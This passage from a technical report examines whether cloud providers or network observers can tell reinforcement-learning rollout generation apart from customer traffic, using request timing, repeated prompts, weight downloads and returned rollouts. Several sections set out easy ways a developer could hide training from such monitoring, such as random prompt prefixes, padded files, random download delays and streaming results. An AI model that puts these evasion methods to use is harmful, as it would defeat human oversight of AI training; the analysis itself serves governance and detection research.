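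All 1,024 rollouts start together. If their lengths are exponentially distributed, the longest is on average about 7.5 times the mean (the natural logarithm of 1,024, plus 0.58), so the last rollout finishes after about 25 minutes. That ratio is within the range of 5 to 9 from the Qoder run. If 1,024 customer requests are spread over the same 25 minutes, one arrives about every 1.5 seconds.

Now suppose the trainer sends its next batch as soon as the last rollout finishes. Out of every 1,024 gaps between requests, 1,023 are close to zero and one lasts 25 minutes. For a batch of n requests, this gives

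CV = √(n − 1) = √1,023 ≈ 32

Independent customers would have a CV of 1.

The trainer's prompts also repeat much more than customers' prompts do. The trainer sends 16 identical copies of each prompt, so only 64,000 of its 1,024,000 prompt tokens are distinct. Serving software can keep the KV cache of a prompt and reuse it for the other 15 copies, so up to 94% of the prompt tokens need no new computation. Customers' prompts can overlap too, because many applications put the same standing instructions in front of every message, but the overlap ends where the customer's own text begins. If those instructions take up 300 of a prompt's 1,000 tokens, almost 30% of the customers' prompt tokens are reusable.

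The load on the machines also changes differently over time:

| Minutes after the batch starts | Rollouts still running | Customer requests running |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,024 | about 136 |
| 5 | 228 | about 136 |
| 10 | 51 | about 136 |
| 15 | 11 | about 136 |
| 20 | 2 or 3 | about 136 |

The customer figure is the arrival rate multiplied by the average duration, for a service already running when timing began. It would normally vary by about a dozen either way. The rollout figures are averages, and in practice the last few rollouts would speed up as the machines emptied.

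*Beat the long tail* (2025) reports a measured profile with a similar shape. The number of responses in progress fell sharply after roughly 100 decode steps.

### How asynchronous generation smooths the pattern

Asynchronous training can remove most of the decline in load by replacing each rollout as it finishes. If the trainer in the example keeps 136 rollouts running at all times, the load is flat and a new rollout starts every 1.5 seconds on average, the same rate at which the customers' requests arrived. Each start depends on when an unrelated earlier rollout finished, so after a while the starts are spread out almost at random and the CV falls to about 1.

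Group sampling keeps some of the burstiness. If the system releases 16 copies of a prompt together, and the groups start at random times, 15 of every 16 gaps between requests are close to zero. The CV is then √(2 × 16 − 1), or about 5.6. That would stand out against reasoning traffic, but a few customers who submit small batches could produce the same figure.

Agent tasks make the pattern even less clear, because every turn is a new request that arrives whenever the sandbox finishes its work. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that, for long agent tasks, even pausing at the end of each batch left machines idle while the longest rollouts finished. The paper also reports using fully asynchronous training for some models.

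Stragglers still cause delays in an asynchronous run, mainly for the trainer. In the asynchronous Qoder run, one iteration lasted 1.5 hours, and the trainer spent up to 62% of an iteration waiting for enough finished rollouts. An observer watching only the workers might find them busy throughout, apart from a pause in new requests at each weight update.

Some developers no longer use group sampling either. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) generated one rollout per prompt to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that another single-rollout method scored within half a point of a strengthened group-based one. So a developer can give up repeated prompts, which are probably the best sign of rollout generation in the request stream, without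 an obvious loss in quality. The same prompt would then reappear only on the next pass through the data, which might be days away.

The number of requests may still rise slowly over a training run, because many systems discard groups of rollouts that are no use for learning, such as those in which every rollout succeeds. *ARC* (2026) recorded 88 production steps in which the share of groups kept fell from 53% to 27%. To get 64 usable groups, a trainer would have to generate about 121 at the first rate and 237 at the second. Requests from a growing business also increase every week, so a rise alone does not distinguish rollout generation from customer traffic.

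### Which observer can see what

| Difference | Provider running the serving software | Provider renting out bare machines | Network observer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arrival times | Yes | Partly, from traffic | Partly, if requests cross its links |
| Repeated prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Output lengths | Yes | Rough estimate from traffic | Rough estimate from traffic |
| Load over time | Yes | Yes, from utilization and power | Only indirectly |
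| Waits for tools | Yes, as gaps between turns | Partly | Partly |

A provider that runs the serving software knows each request's time, account, prompt and reply length. Nobody has to read the prompts, because software that reuses KV caches already checks whether a new prompt begins like an old one and can report how often that happens. A high rate isn't enough to identify rollout generation, though. Hong and colleagues measured 92.4% in one well-tuned setup, but agents sent nearly all of the requests, and an agent resends its history at every turn. A customer's agent would produce a high rate for the same reason. To identify rollouts, the provider would have to count complete prompts that arrive several times from separate sessions.

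The format of the requests does little to distinguish rollouts from customer traffic. Rollouts in *Avalon-M1* (2026) went through an interface compatible with OpenAI's public one, which many customer applications also use. But the server also recorded the probability the model assigned to each token it chose, because the trainer needed those figures. Few chat applications use them, so an account that requests them with every reply would be somewhat unusual.

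Often no outside party can read the requests, because a developer training its own model usually runs its own serving software on machines it owns or rents. A provider of bare machines would see utilization, power use and encrypted traffic. It could recognize the rise and decline in activity during a synchronous run, and perhaps a surge of connections to sandboxes. It couldn't tell that 16 answers were to the same prompt, because a prompt of 1,000 tokens is only a few kilobytes and the trainer might send it once and ask for 16 answers.

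Full access to one machine's requests may not be enough to identify rollout generation. If 16 workers share the batch in the example, each gets 64 rollouts. These could be four complete groups, or one rollout from each of the 64 prompts, so that no worker receives the same prompt twice. Keeping the copies together helps routing software reuse caches, as NVIDIA's tries to do. Customer and rollout requests also mix when a company uses the same fleet for both, as *ROSE* (2026) proposes.

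### Legitimate work with the same shape

Providers receive much of their ordinary work in batches. *Echo* (2025) lists text summarization, data annotation, model benchmarking and synthetic data generation among the jobs that customers submit this way, often through a cheaper interface with loose time limits. Providers have an incentive to run these jobs overnight, when fewer people are chatting and machines would otherwise be idle. *BlendServe* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes batch use as increasingly popular.

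An overnight batch job can therefore send its requests all at once, keep the load flat through the night and tolerate delay. Its prompts often begin with the same text, too. Zheng, Ji and colleagues note in *BatchLLM* that industrial batch tasks usually share part of their prompts. Long outputs don't reliably separate batch jobs from rollout generation either, since *BatchGen* (2026) treats jobs with 2,000 tokens of input and 8,000 of output as a common production pattern. The two are most likely to differ in whether complete prompts repeat. A company that summarizes 1,024 contracts sends the same instructions 1,024 times but each contract only once.

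That test doesn't reliably distinguish rollouts from model evaluations. Evaluators often run the same question many times to average out luck, and their tasks can involve the same sandboxes, tests and long answers as rollouts. The two streams could be identical for an hour or so, though their volume over a month would usually tell them apart. An evaluation with 500 tasks and 16 attempts at each ends after 8,000 attempts. Reflection's Beam run completed more than 40 rollouts a second for four weeks, which is 8,000 about every 200 seconds. Smaller training runs are harder to tell apart from evaluations at a laboratory that tests every new version of its models.

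Synthetic data generation can resemble rollout generation even more closely. A developer may ask a finished model for 16 answers to each problem, keep the best and train another model on them. The requests can be identical to rollout requests, although the model answering them doesn't change. Whether flagging this workload is a false alarm depends on the rule, because the output becomes training data but no reinforcement learning takes place.

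Coding agents that make several attempts at a task are probably the hardest case for request-based detection. A customer's software might start eight agents on the same bug, let each run the tests in its own sandbox and keep the best solution. This traffic would have identical prompts, uneven finishing times and waits for tests, like a group of rollouts. Developers are also building models for this kind of use. *Avalon-M1* describes training that included a mode in which several agents work in parallel on a user's task. There seem to be no published production figures on how often customers run agents this way.

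A public coding service might still be distinguishable by its range of customers. They bring their own code, many stop work in the evening, and they rarely resend a bug they sent last month, while a trainer keeps drawing on the same list of tasks. But one large company running coding agents on rented machines would have much less of that variety, and a provider of bare machines couldn't see the tasks anyway.

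A developer could also hide the repetition with little extra computation by starting each copy of a prompt with a different line of random text. The serving software would then no longer find a match. In the example, the machines would process 960,000 more prompt tokens on top of roughly 10 million output tokens, which is about 9% more arithmetic. Agents could still reuse their own histories from one turn to the next, so most of the extra work would come in the first turn.

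### No published test of separability

No published study seems to have measured how accurately anyone can tell rollout requests from customer requests. Gholipour and colleagues compare the two property by property, but they do so to make rollouts more efficient.

The public traces wouldn't be enough to settle the question. The marketplace's data set records each request's time, model, and numbers of input and output tokens. A week-long Azure trace from October 2024 records times, lengths and numbers of images. Neither shows which prompts were identical, so a classifier built on them couldn't use repeated prompts as a signal.

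Request lengths alone cannot distinguish rollout generation from customer traffic. Gholipour and colleagues turned each record in the Azure trace of real customer traffic into a reinforcement learning prompt with the same input and output lengths, then trained a 32-billion-parameter model on those prompts. The training run therefore had the same length profile as the customer traffic, and rollouts took up 49% of the average step.

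A proper test would need request logs from rollouts, evaluations, batch jobs and customers' coding agents, with each prompt replaced by a code that shows only whether two prompts match. It would also have to report the false alarm rate per account, because most accounts aren't generating rollouts. At a rate of 1%, it would wrongly flag about 24 of the 2,412 clients of that one small Alibaba model.

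## What repeated weight downloads give away

A developer can easily disguise repeated prompts, but its rollout workers still need new weights. Reinforcement learning corrects the policy's own mistakes, and a rollout from an old version contains that version's mistakes. If training has since made one kind of mistake rare, the policy learns little from more examples of it, and the old rollouts don't include any mistakes that the new version has started to make.

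Training software tracks weight versions. NVIDIA's *Train with Async GRPO* gives an example that limits policy lag to one update. The trainer can use a rollout generated with version 10 of the weights in training steps 10 and 11, but discards it at step 12. A worker that kept using version 10 would soon produce only rollouts that the trainer discards.

An ordinary server loads a finished model when it starts and can answer customers with the same weights for months, so it has no deadline for fetching new ones.

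### How INTELLECT-2 sent out its weights

INTELLECT-2, from May 2025, is a good early example because Jaghouar and colleagues published the whole procedure. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters. The trainer ran on a cluster they controlled, and the workers belonged to volunteers. Each new version travelled as follows:

1. The trainer finished a step and released a checkpoint, a complete copy of the weights. It took up 62 gigabytes, split into pieces called shards.
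2. Relay servers copied the shards and passed them on as they arrived, so a worker could start downloading before any relay had the whole checkpoint.
3. Each worker chose among the relays at random, but favoured those that had been fast and reliable. To get its first estimates, it requested a dummy file from every relay.
4. The worker reassembled the checkpoint, computed a hash (a short fingerprint of the file) and compared it with the trainer's. If the two differed, the worker dropped that checkpoint and tried the next one, because a second download would probably have finished too late to be useful.
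5. The worker asked a central counter which training step still needed rollouts, generated some, and uploaded them with a proof of which model it had run.

The broadcast took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 megabits (74 megabytes) a second. Each training step took 21 to 22 minutes. If a new checkpoint was broadcast after every step, a typical worker would have been downloading weights almost two thirds of the time.

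Because the broadcast was so slow, the trainer used rollouts that were two steps old. Each step contained eight optimizer updates, so the lag was about 16 updates, the unit most other runs use. In a trial with a much smaller model, lags of up to four steps did no visible harm to learning. The relays kept only the last five checkpoints, partly to save disk space and partly because the trainer usually rejected rollouts from older ones.

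This design would have been easy to spot for anyone who could watch a relay. The relays' firewalls admitted only active workers, so a log of successful connections to a relay would have come close to a membership list. (Jaghouar and colleagues decided against letting workers pass weights to each other, partly because that would have shown the workers one another's addresses.)

### How a full download compares with text

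Take a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, and a worker that downloads all of it every ten minutes:

14 GB / 600 s ≈ 23 MB/s

Suppose the machine generates 10,000 tokens a second. In a compact format of two bytes per token, this comes to

10,000 × 2 bytes = 20 kB/s

so the weights take up more than a thousand times as much traffic as the generated text.

Real text traffic can be much heavier than that. Many services stream each token in its own message, with labels and formatting around it. At 200 bytes per message, the same output uses 2 MB/s. Agents also resend long histories. In the stream recorded at StepFun, the median input for agent rollouts was about 255 times as long as the median output. At that ratio, the machine would receive about 5 MB/s of text. Downloading the full weights every ten minutes still averages more than four times that rate.

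An observer can also use the direction of network traffic to tell the two apart. A rollout worker that repeatedly downloads weights receives far more data than it sends, while a server that generates long answers to short prompts sends more than it receives.

### Sending only the weights that changed

Developers have a commercial reason to shrink these transfers, because GPUs sit idle while they wait for weights. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) consider a 7-billion-parameter model with 50 seconds of computing between transfers. Keeping the GPUs busy 90% of the time would require a connection of about 20 gigabits a second for each worker if full checkpoints were sent, but only about 0.2 gigabits a second with their method, PULSE.

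PULSE relies on rounding. Workers often store weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with only 128 values between one power of two and the next. A weight of 0.01 has to move by roughly 0.00004 before its BF16 value changes. The learning rate in these runs was 0.000003, and a single update with the Adam optimizer typically moves a weight by about that much. The value a worker stores would therefore change only after about 13 updates in the same direction. The trainer keeps a more precise 32-bit copy, where these small changes add up.

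Miahi and Belilovsky measured how many BF16 weights change in each update, using five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 400 updates per model. On average, about 99% of the weights were identical before and after an update, and the share never fell below 98%. A trainer can therefore send only the positions and new values of the weights that changed, and the worker ends up with exactly the same weights as after a full download.

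They then used the method in grail, a system that trains over the public internet and distributes weights through relays like INTELLECT-2's. In six runs with 7-billion-parameter models, the average upload was 108 megabytes, about 130 times smaller than the full 14 gigabytes of weights.

For the worker in the example, an update of 1% of the full size means

140 MB / 600 s ≈ 233 kB/s

That is still about twelve times the compact text, but only about a ninth of the streamed text and a twentieth of what the agents' histories would bring in. An observer comparing averages would notice it on a machine that exchanges little besides compact text, but could easily miss it elsewhere.

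*Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026), from the open-model host Hugging Face, presents an open-source version. The trainer uploads each update to a storage bucket, an online folder that programs can read and write, and the rollout servers fetch it from there. For a model with 0.6 billion parameters, the update shrank from 1.2 gigabytes to between 20 and 35 megabytes. The reduction is smaller than PULSE's because the format uses six bytes for each changed weight, four for its position and two for its value, and doesn't compress the positions.

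By default, every tenth transfer in this system is a full copy, which lets a new server catch up without replaying the entire history. Servers that are already running seem to load the full copy as well. If they download all of it, these copies dominate the traffic. With ten-minute transfers, the 7-billion-parameter worker would average

(14 GB + 9 × 140 MB) / 6,000 s ≈ 2.5 MB/s

or about eleven times the rate for the changed weights alone. An operator could avoid this by sending full copies only to new servers.

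For the largest models, even a small fraction of the weights is a lot of data. Hugging Face cites a measurement by the inference company Fireworks on a trillion-parameter model, whose updates averaged 20.3 gibibytes out of 1,024, or just under 2%. A copy of the model that received one every ten minutes would download about 36 MB/s, a higher rate than the small model's full download. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a model with 3 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, 1% of that model is 60 gigabytes, almost exactly the size of INTELLECT-2's full checkpoint. Smaller updates therefore hide small models much better than large ones, although a large model also runs on more GPUs and can carry more customer traffic.

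The 99% figure also depends on the low learning rates typical of reinforcement learning, and Miahi and Belilovsky warn that it may not hold for optimizers other than Adam, such as Muon.

### Adapters of a few megabytes

Training a LoRA adapter avoids the problem at its source, because the original weights never change. For a weight matrix with d rows and k columns, the trainer learns two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. If the adapter has rank r, they contain

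r × (d + k)

numbers instead of d × k. For a square matrix 4,096 wide and a rank of 1, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Across all the layers of a model shaped like Meta's Llama 2 7B, a rank-1 adapter has about 2.5 million numbers, or 5 megabytes. Every ten minutes, this gives

5 MB / 600 s ≈ 8.3 kB/s

which is less than half the traffic of even the compact text.

Such a tiny adapter can be enough because reinforcement learning extracts so little information from each attempt. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* estimates roughly one bit per attempt and recommends lower ranks than for other kinds of training. Developers can't always use an adapter this small, because one that is too small for its data learns less than full training would.

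*Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a working system of this kind. The trainer and the rollout servers run on separate machines that share a storage bucket. Only the adapter passes through the bucket, and a small program in front of the servers sends them all a command to load each new version. Each worker still has to obtain the original model when it starts, as an ordinary server does.

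### Downloading less often

A developer that tolerates more policy lag can also send weights less often. The usual way to learn from old rollouts is importance sampling, which multiplies each token's influence by

π / μ

where μ is the probability that the worker's version gave the token when it generated it, and π is the probability that the trainer's current version gives it. A token that had a probability of 0.2 then and 0.3 now counts one and a half times. As the versions drift apart, some ratios become extreme, and a few tokens can dominate an update and destabilize the run.

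The worker and the trainer usually run different software, which computes slightly different probabilities even from identical weights, so the ratio reflects this mismatch as well as the age of the weights. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the two sides computed the same probabilities from the same weights, plain importance sampling could cope with the remaining lag. The paper's method, REINFORCE Zero, stayed stable for 20,000 updates. It learned at lags of 2 and 8 updates on mathematics and 64 on tasks that involve tools, and its training steps ran up to 2.4 times as fast as in synchronous training. Exact agreement slowed rollout generation by 8.7% in an earlier test on another model.

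*Stable Asynchrony* (2026) reports stable training at an even longer lag of 128 steps. According to the paper, earlier methods of limiting extreme ratios work at low lag but are not robust at high lag.

Common practice is more cautious. OpenRLHF's *Async Training & Partial Rollout*, a guide to another open-source training program, recommends starting with a lag of about one update and raising it only if the trainer has to wait for rollouts. But the blog post *Is Frontier Asynchronous RL Solved?* notes that caps on lag limit the speedup, especially on long tasks, so developers of agents have good reason to raise the caps.

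Many systems that permit a high lag still send out every update, but a worker doesn't have to fetch them all. If the trainer makes an update every ten minutes, the worker's average traffic depends on how many it skips:

| What the worker downloads | Every update (10 minutes) | Every 8th update (80 minutes) | Every 64th update (10 h 40 min) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full weights, 14 GB | 23 MB/s | 2.9 MB/s | 365 kB/s |
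| Changed weights only, 140 MB per update | 233 kB/s | Up to 58 kB/s | Not known |
| Adapter, 5 MB | 8.3 kB/s | 1.0 kB/s | 0.13 kB/s |

The compact text still uses 20 kB/s. In practice the worker would need to download weights somewhat more often than the lag alone would require, because its rollouts keep aging while they run and wait for the trainer.

The middle row falls because many of the same weights change repeatedly. Miahi and Belilovsky found that more than 98% of BF16 weights were identical after eight updates, so one download combining all eight updates is at most about 280 megabytes, compared with about 1.1 gigabytes for eight separate downloads. They don't give a figure for 64 updates. If 5% of the weights had changed by then, the average would be about 18 kB/s, roughly the same as for the text.

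The same comparison also gives the download interval at which a worker's weight traffic equals its text traffic. That interval is eight days for the full model, two hours for the 1% update, and four minutes for the adapter. If a worker downloads every ten minutes, any file under 12 megabytes produces less traffic than the text.

This research aims to save bandwidth and keep expensive chips working, not to hide from anyone. But an inspector who looks for rollout workers by the size of their downloads is relying on an inefficiency that developers are removing.

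### What an observer can still see

Average rates hide short bursts of traffic. On a gigabit connection, a 140-megabyte update arrives in little more than a second, while the machine sends out perhaps 20 kilobytes of compact text. An observer who records the size and time of each connection would see a clear spike. The 5-megabyte adapter also produces a spike, but a customer uploading a scanned document produces one too.

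Regular download timing may be a better sign. A trainer that needs the same number of rollouts for every update will release new weights at a fairly steady pace, day and night, until the run ends. The gaps between downloads would then have a coefficient of variation close to zero, compared with 1 for independent events. The pace can drift when rollouts get longer or the trainer discards more of them, and there seem to be no published measurements of how regular real runs are. Where every tenth transfer is a full copy, the large downloads would also be regular, with gaps about ten times as long.

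Workers also tend to fetch updates from one place. In the Hugging Face system, any number of servers can read the same update from the same bucket, and the trainer doesn't need to track how many there are. Cursor's trainer for Composer 2 similarly writes compressed updates to a shared bucket at every step, according to the same article. Clusters in other regions download them and rebuild the weights without connecting directly to the trainer.

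In this arrangement, the company that hosts the bucket can see one account add a new file every few minutes and a stable group of machines download each file soon afterwards, even if it can't read the contents. The provider that rents out the GPUs sees only that its machines contact a storage service. A network observer sees encrypted connections to an address that many unrelated customers also use, which are less revealing than connections to INTELLECT-2's dedicated relays.

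File sizes could help link those machines. The number of changed weights varies, so updates differ in size. If 50 machines all receive 27.4 megabytes within a minute, and ten minutes later the same 50 all receive 31.2 megabytes, they are very probably fetching the same files. Adapters of a fixed rank stay the same size throughout a run, so every machine would instead receive a long series of downloads of the same size. Encryption adds a little to the size of a download but doesn't hide it.

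Downloads are stronger evidence of rollout generation when they coincide with activity on the chip. In one synchronization that Hugging Face logged, the server stopped generating for 1.1 seconds to load an update. Workers that load updates partway through their rollouts then recompute their KV caches. A download, a short pause and a burst of prefill on dozens of machines at nearly the same time would be hard to explain as customer traffic, even if each download were only a few megabytes. A cloud provider could in principle combine records of downloads and chip activity, but a network observer can see only the downloads.

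Some providers know which deployments are used for reinforcement learning without having to infer it. Fireworks sells a service in which the trainer writes new weights to a bucket, and an inference deployment watches that bucket and swaps them in without restarting. Its documentation describes this as a step in reinforcement learning, so Fireworks knows what those deployments are for. Standard serving software has similar functions. The vLLM documentation lists commands that label and report the current weight version, and describes pausing and resuming generation around an update. A provider that operates vLLM for its customers could log those commands, but one that rents out bare machines normally couldn't.

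A developer could hide the pattern in several easy ways. One machine in each building could download the file and share it over the local network, which would reduce 50 matching downloads to one. The trainer could pad every file to the same length, and the workers could wait a random time before fetching it. Waiting is practical if the training tolerates high lag. At Qwen-CUA's pace, an hour's delay adds about nine updates of lag, which is more than double that run's cap but a small part of a 64-update lag. A cap on the data entering a cluster wouldn't stop the downloads unless it was tight enough to block files of a few megabytes.

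### Ordinary reasons to download weights

Companies that serve customers also download weights, and any one of those downloads can look exactly like part of a training run. The differences appear over days:

| Cause | What each machine downloads | How often | Do many machines fetch it together? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollout generation | A new version: full weights, changed weights or an adapter | Every few minutes to hours, throughout the run | Usually |
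| New servers starting | A full model that already exists | Once per start | Only if many start at once |
| Model release | A new full model | Once per release | Yes |
| Customers' adapters | Many different small files, old and new | As requests come in | Seldom |
| Evaluation of a model in training | Each saved version | Whenever the trainer saves one | Only in large evaluations |

New servers are the most common source of large downloads. A growing service might start one every ten minutes, and its total download traffic would then be 23 MB/s, the same as that of the single rollout worker in the example. An observer who counts downloads by machine could easily tell the two apart, because each new server downloads the model only once. Interruptible machines complicate this a little, since a provider may reclaim and restart them many times a day, but they would download the same file each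 time.

A model release looks just like a single broadcast because every machine fetches a large new file at about the same time, but releases happen less often. One 14-gigabyte release a week averages 23 kB/s, a thousandth of the rate for a download every ten minutes. No company releases new models to customers as often as the Qwen-CUA run updated its policy. But if that run's workers had fetched only every 64th of its 1,000 updates, they would have downloaded about 16 versions, or one every seven and a half hours. That would look similar to a company testing a new version on some of its customers every day.

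Customers' adapters are the closest match in size to the weight updates in a reinforcement learning run. A provider may store thousands of them and load each one onto a GPU when a request for it arrives. This traffic follows demand, so it should slow down when the customers are asleep, and popular adapters will be loaded repeatedly. A run that trains an adapter instead loads a new file, uses it until the next one is ready, and then has little reason to load it again. The storage host can see this difference, but an outside observer who sees only a few megabytes arriving from a storage service probably can't, particularly if one machine both serves customers' adapters and generates rollouts.

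Fleets of servers regularly fetch software updates, search indexes and lists of blocked addresses from a common source, often on a fixed timetable, so a small weight download, such as a 5-megabyte adapter, is easy to mistake for one of these. There seem to be no published counts of how often these downloads happen on inference machines, so nobody can yet estimate the false alarm rate of a detector that looks for regular, simultaneous downloads.

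Evaluation is hard to rule out because a laboratory that tests every saved version of a model in training has machines that fetch new weights from a trainer, run inference on them and wait for more. Those machines serve a training run even though their output may never be used to train the model. Some training methods other than reinforcement learning also need fresh weights. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes text and a stronger model scores it. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing*, a survey of 16 open-source training libraries, notes that the structure is the same as in GRPO, with the stronger model in place of the usual reward. The downloads would look the same, so an observer could use them to connect the machines to training but not to tell which kind.

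## What returning the results gives away

A trainer computes gradients from rollout tokens, so a rollout worker has to send back the full text of every rollout as well as fetch new weights. A laboratory that only evaluates a model needs just the scores.

### What a worker sends

A returned rollout is mostly a list of token identifiers, the numbers that stand for tokens in the model's vocabulary. Each identifier often comes with the probability that the worker's version of the policy assigned to that token, which the trainer uses for importance sampling. At four bytes each, the two numbers take up eight bytes per token. A few short entries record the rollout's prompt, its score, and the version of the weights that generated it.

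Runs differ in what the workers send back. Jaghouar and colleagues had INTELLECT-2's trainer compute the probabilities itself, because the ones from the workers' software weren't numerically stable. The workers did report scores, and they ran the tests for coding tasks on their own machines. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) point out in *Hail to the Thief* that the machines in some decentralized systems exchange only the completed answers.

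INTELLECT-2 and grail also require evidence that the right model ran, because a volunteer could otherwise save money by running a smaller one. This evidence is a summary of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that its last layer produces for each token.

INTELLECT-2 used the method that Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, introduced. For every 32 tokens, the worker picks out the 128 largest activations, which rounding differences between GPUs disturb least. Listing each one's position and value would take six bytes. The worker instead finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points and sends its coefficients, at two bytes each, plus two bytes for decoding:

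128 × 2 + 2 = 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about 8 bytes per token

For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full activations for the same 32 tokens would take about 262,000 bytes.

The method in Templar Research's *grail-v0* is more compact. For each token, the worker takes the 32 largest activations and rounds each to a whole number between −15 and 15. It then multiplies them by random whole numbers and adds up the results to get a sum that fits into four bytes.

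These proofs don't help an outsider spot rollouts. Encryption hides them, and a developer that trusts its own machines can leave them out. Even a readable proof would be weak evidence of training, because Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC to let ordinary customers check which model an inference company was running for them.

### Why volume is a poor signal

A rollout of 8,000 tokens at eight bytes each takes up

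8,000 × 8 = 64 kB

and a group of 16 takes up about 1 MB before compression. Streaming the same text to a customer, at the earlier figure of 200 bytes per token, takes far more:

| Format | Bytes per token | One answer of 8,000 tokens | 16 answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | about 4.5 | 36 kB | 0.6 MB |
| Rollout with probabilities | 8 | 64 kB | 1.0 MB |
| Rollout with a grail proof | 12 | 96 kB | 1.5 MB |
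| Rollout with a TOPLOC proof | about 16 | 129 kB | 2.1 MB |
| Text streamed token by token | 200 | 1.6 MB | 25.6 MB |

An observer looking for heavy uploads would therefore find the chatbots first. Light uploads aren't distinctive either, because some providers put many tokens in each message. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), a Microsoft study of encrypted chatbot traffic, estimated that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens at a time. If each message carried 195 bytes of packaging, the total would be about 8 bytes per token, the same as for the rollout.

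Comparing uploads with downloads can distinguish rollout generation from ordinary serving for some runs. INTELLECT-2 trained on 4,096 rollouts per step, with 16 answers to each of 256 prompts. In the main run, the prompts specified answer lengths between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens. If the answers averaged 6,000 tokens, with 12 bytes per token for the identifier and the proof, all the workers together would have returned about 295 MB for each step's training batch, while each worker downloaded 62 GB of weights.

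Compressed weight updates, such as the 108 MB ones that Miahi and Belilovsky measured on grail, can bring download and upload sizes much closer together. In an earlier grail run with a smaller model, Templar Research found that one A100 GPU with the standard software returned about 128 rollouts per six-minute window, while the most productive participant returned more than 7,000. At 1,000 tokens per rollout and 12 bytes per token, the A100 would upload about 1.5 MB per window and the most productive participant 84 MB, which is nearly as large as a 108 MB download.

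Some rollouts need much bigger records. A trainer for a mixture-of-experts model may use a record of which experts processed each token to send the token to the same ones. If the model has 94 layers and uses 8 experts in each, that adds 752 bytes per token at one byte per choice, or 6 MB for a rollout of 8,000 tokens, which would be more than the streamed chat answer. So the volume of returned data can suggest either training or ordinary serving, depending on choices unrelated to whether the text is for training.

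### Where the output goes, and when

Where the output goes is more informative. A server that responds directly to the public sends text to many addresses, a little at a time. Rollouts tend to leave as finished files and go to one place, because they are usually scored only at the end and group-based training also needs the other rollouts in the group. LMSYS (2026) describes a training framework, Miles, in which the trainer takes in completed groups.

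INTELLECT-2's workers saved their rollouts in Parquet, a common file format for large tables. They uploaded the files to a remote folder through signed links, which each grant permission for a particular upload. In the run with shorter answers, the first file arrived about ten minutes after the weight broadcast ended. Grail's workers each upload to their own storage bucket on Cloudflare's R2 service, and the trainer collects the rollouts from those buckets. A search for a single shared bucket would miss this arrangement, but Cloudflare could see one account reading from all of them.

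Ordinary businesses produce the same patterns. Large services often put a gateway between their customers and their GPUs. The gateway checks accounts, chooses a server and passes the answers on, so each GPU machine sends everything to one address. An observer on the customers' side of the gateway sees many destinations but can't see which machine produced which answer.

An enterprise customer can look much the same without a gateway. For example, an insurer that rents a machine to process claims might send every result to its own application server. Nobody reads the text as it appears, so the insurer doesn't need streaming.

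Batch services most resemble rollout generation. The customer submits a file of requests, and the service later writes a file of answers to a storage bucket. An observer who saw only this upload could not tell it from a file of rollouts.

Agent rollouts can also look like customer traffic. After every turn, the worker sends the model's latest command to a sandbox or to the program that controls the sandbox. If workers contact sandboxes directly, each worker may exchange short messages with hundreds of addresses.

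| Work | Where a GPU machine sends its output | When it sends it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public chatbot without a gateway | Many customers | As the model writes |
| Public chatbot behind a gateway | The gateway | As the model writes |
| One enterprise customer | A few application servers | As the model writes, or when the answer is complete |
| Batch service | A storage bucket | In finished files |
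| Rollouts on single-answer tasks | A collector or storage bucket | In finished files |
| Agent rollouts | Sandboxes or their controller, then a collector | After each turn, then in finished files |

A developer trying to hide could stream its rollouts back in small messages to several addresses. For a worker that generates 10,000 tokens a second, this would raise the upload rate from 80 kB/s to about 2 MB/s, which an ordinary data-centre connection can easily handle.

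### What researchers have inferred from encrypted traffic

When a chatbot streams its answer token by token, an observer can estimate each token's length from the size of its encrypted message and time the gaps between messages. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of an assistant's responses and to infer the topic of 53%.

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out one sensitive topic. They asked 28 commercial models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, repeated each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. Their classifiers received only message sizes and timings. On a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models.

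They then projected the results to a setting with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. Again with 17 models, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

The projections are fragile, though. They fit a test set of about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the total. One false alarm in 2,340 becomes about 4.3 in 10,000, so if the classifier catches half of the target conversations, the share of its alarms that are correct is

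0.5 / (0.5 + 4.3) ≈ 10%

Four of the models have almost exactly this figure. An inspector searching for a few rollout workers among thousands of servers would face the same difficulty and would need a very large sample of innocent traffic to show that a detector was usable.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify the model instead. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten open models 100 times. A random forest identified the right model 97.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also distinguish a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from a version with extra scientific training.

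In a further test, they gave the classifier one type of information at a time. It reached 94.2% accuracy using the pattern of bursts (runs of packets in the same direction), but only 30.2% using total volume and direction. This matters for rollouts because the traffic from sending a finished file doesn't reflect the pace at which the model wrote it. The file crosses the network as fast as the connection allows, perhaps compressed and packed together with 15 others, so the observer mostly learns its total size.

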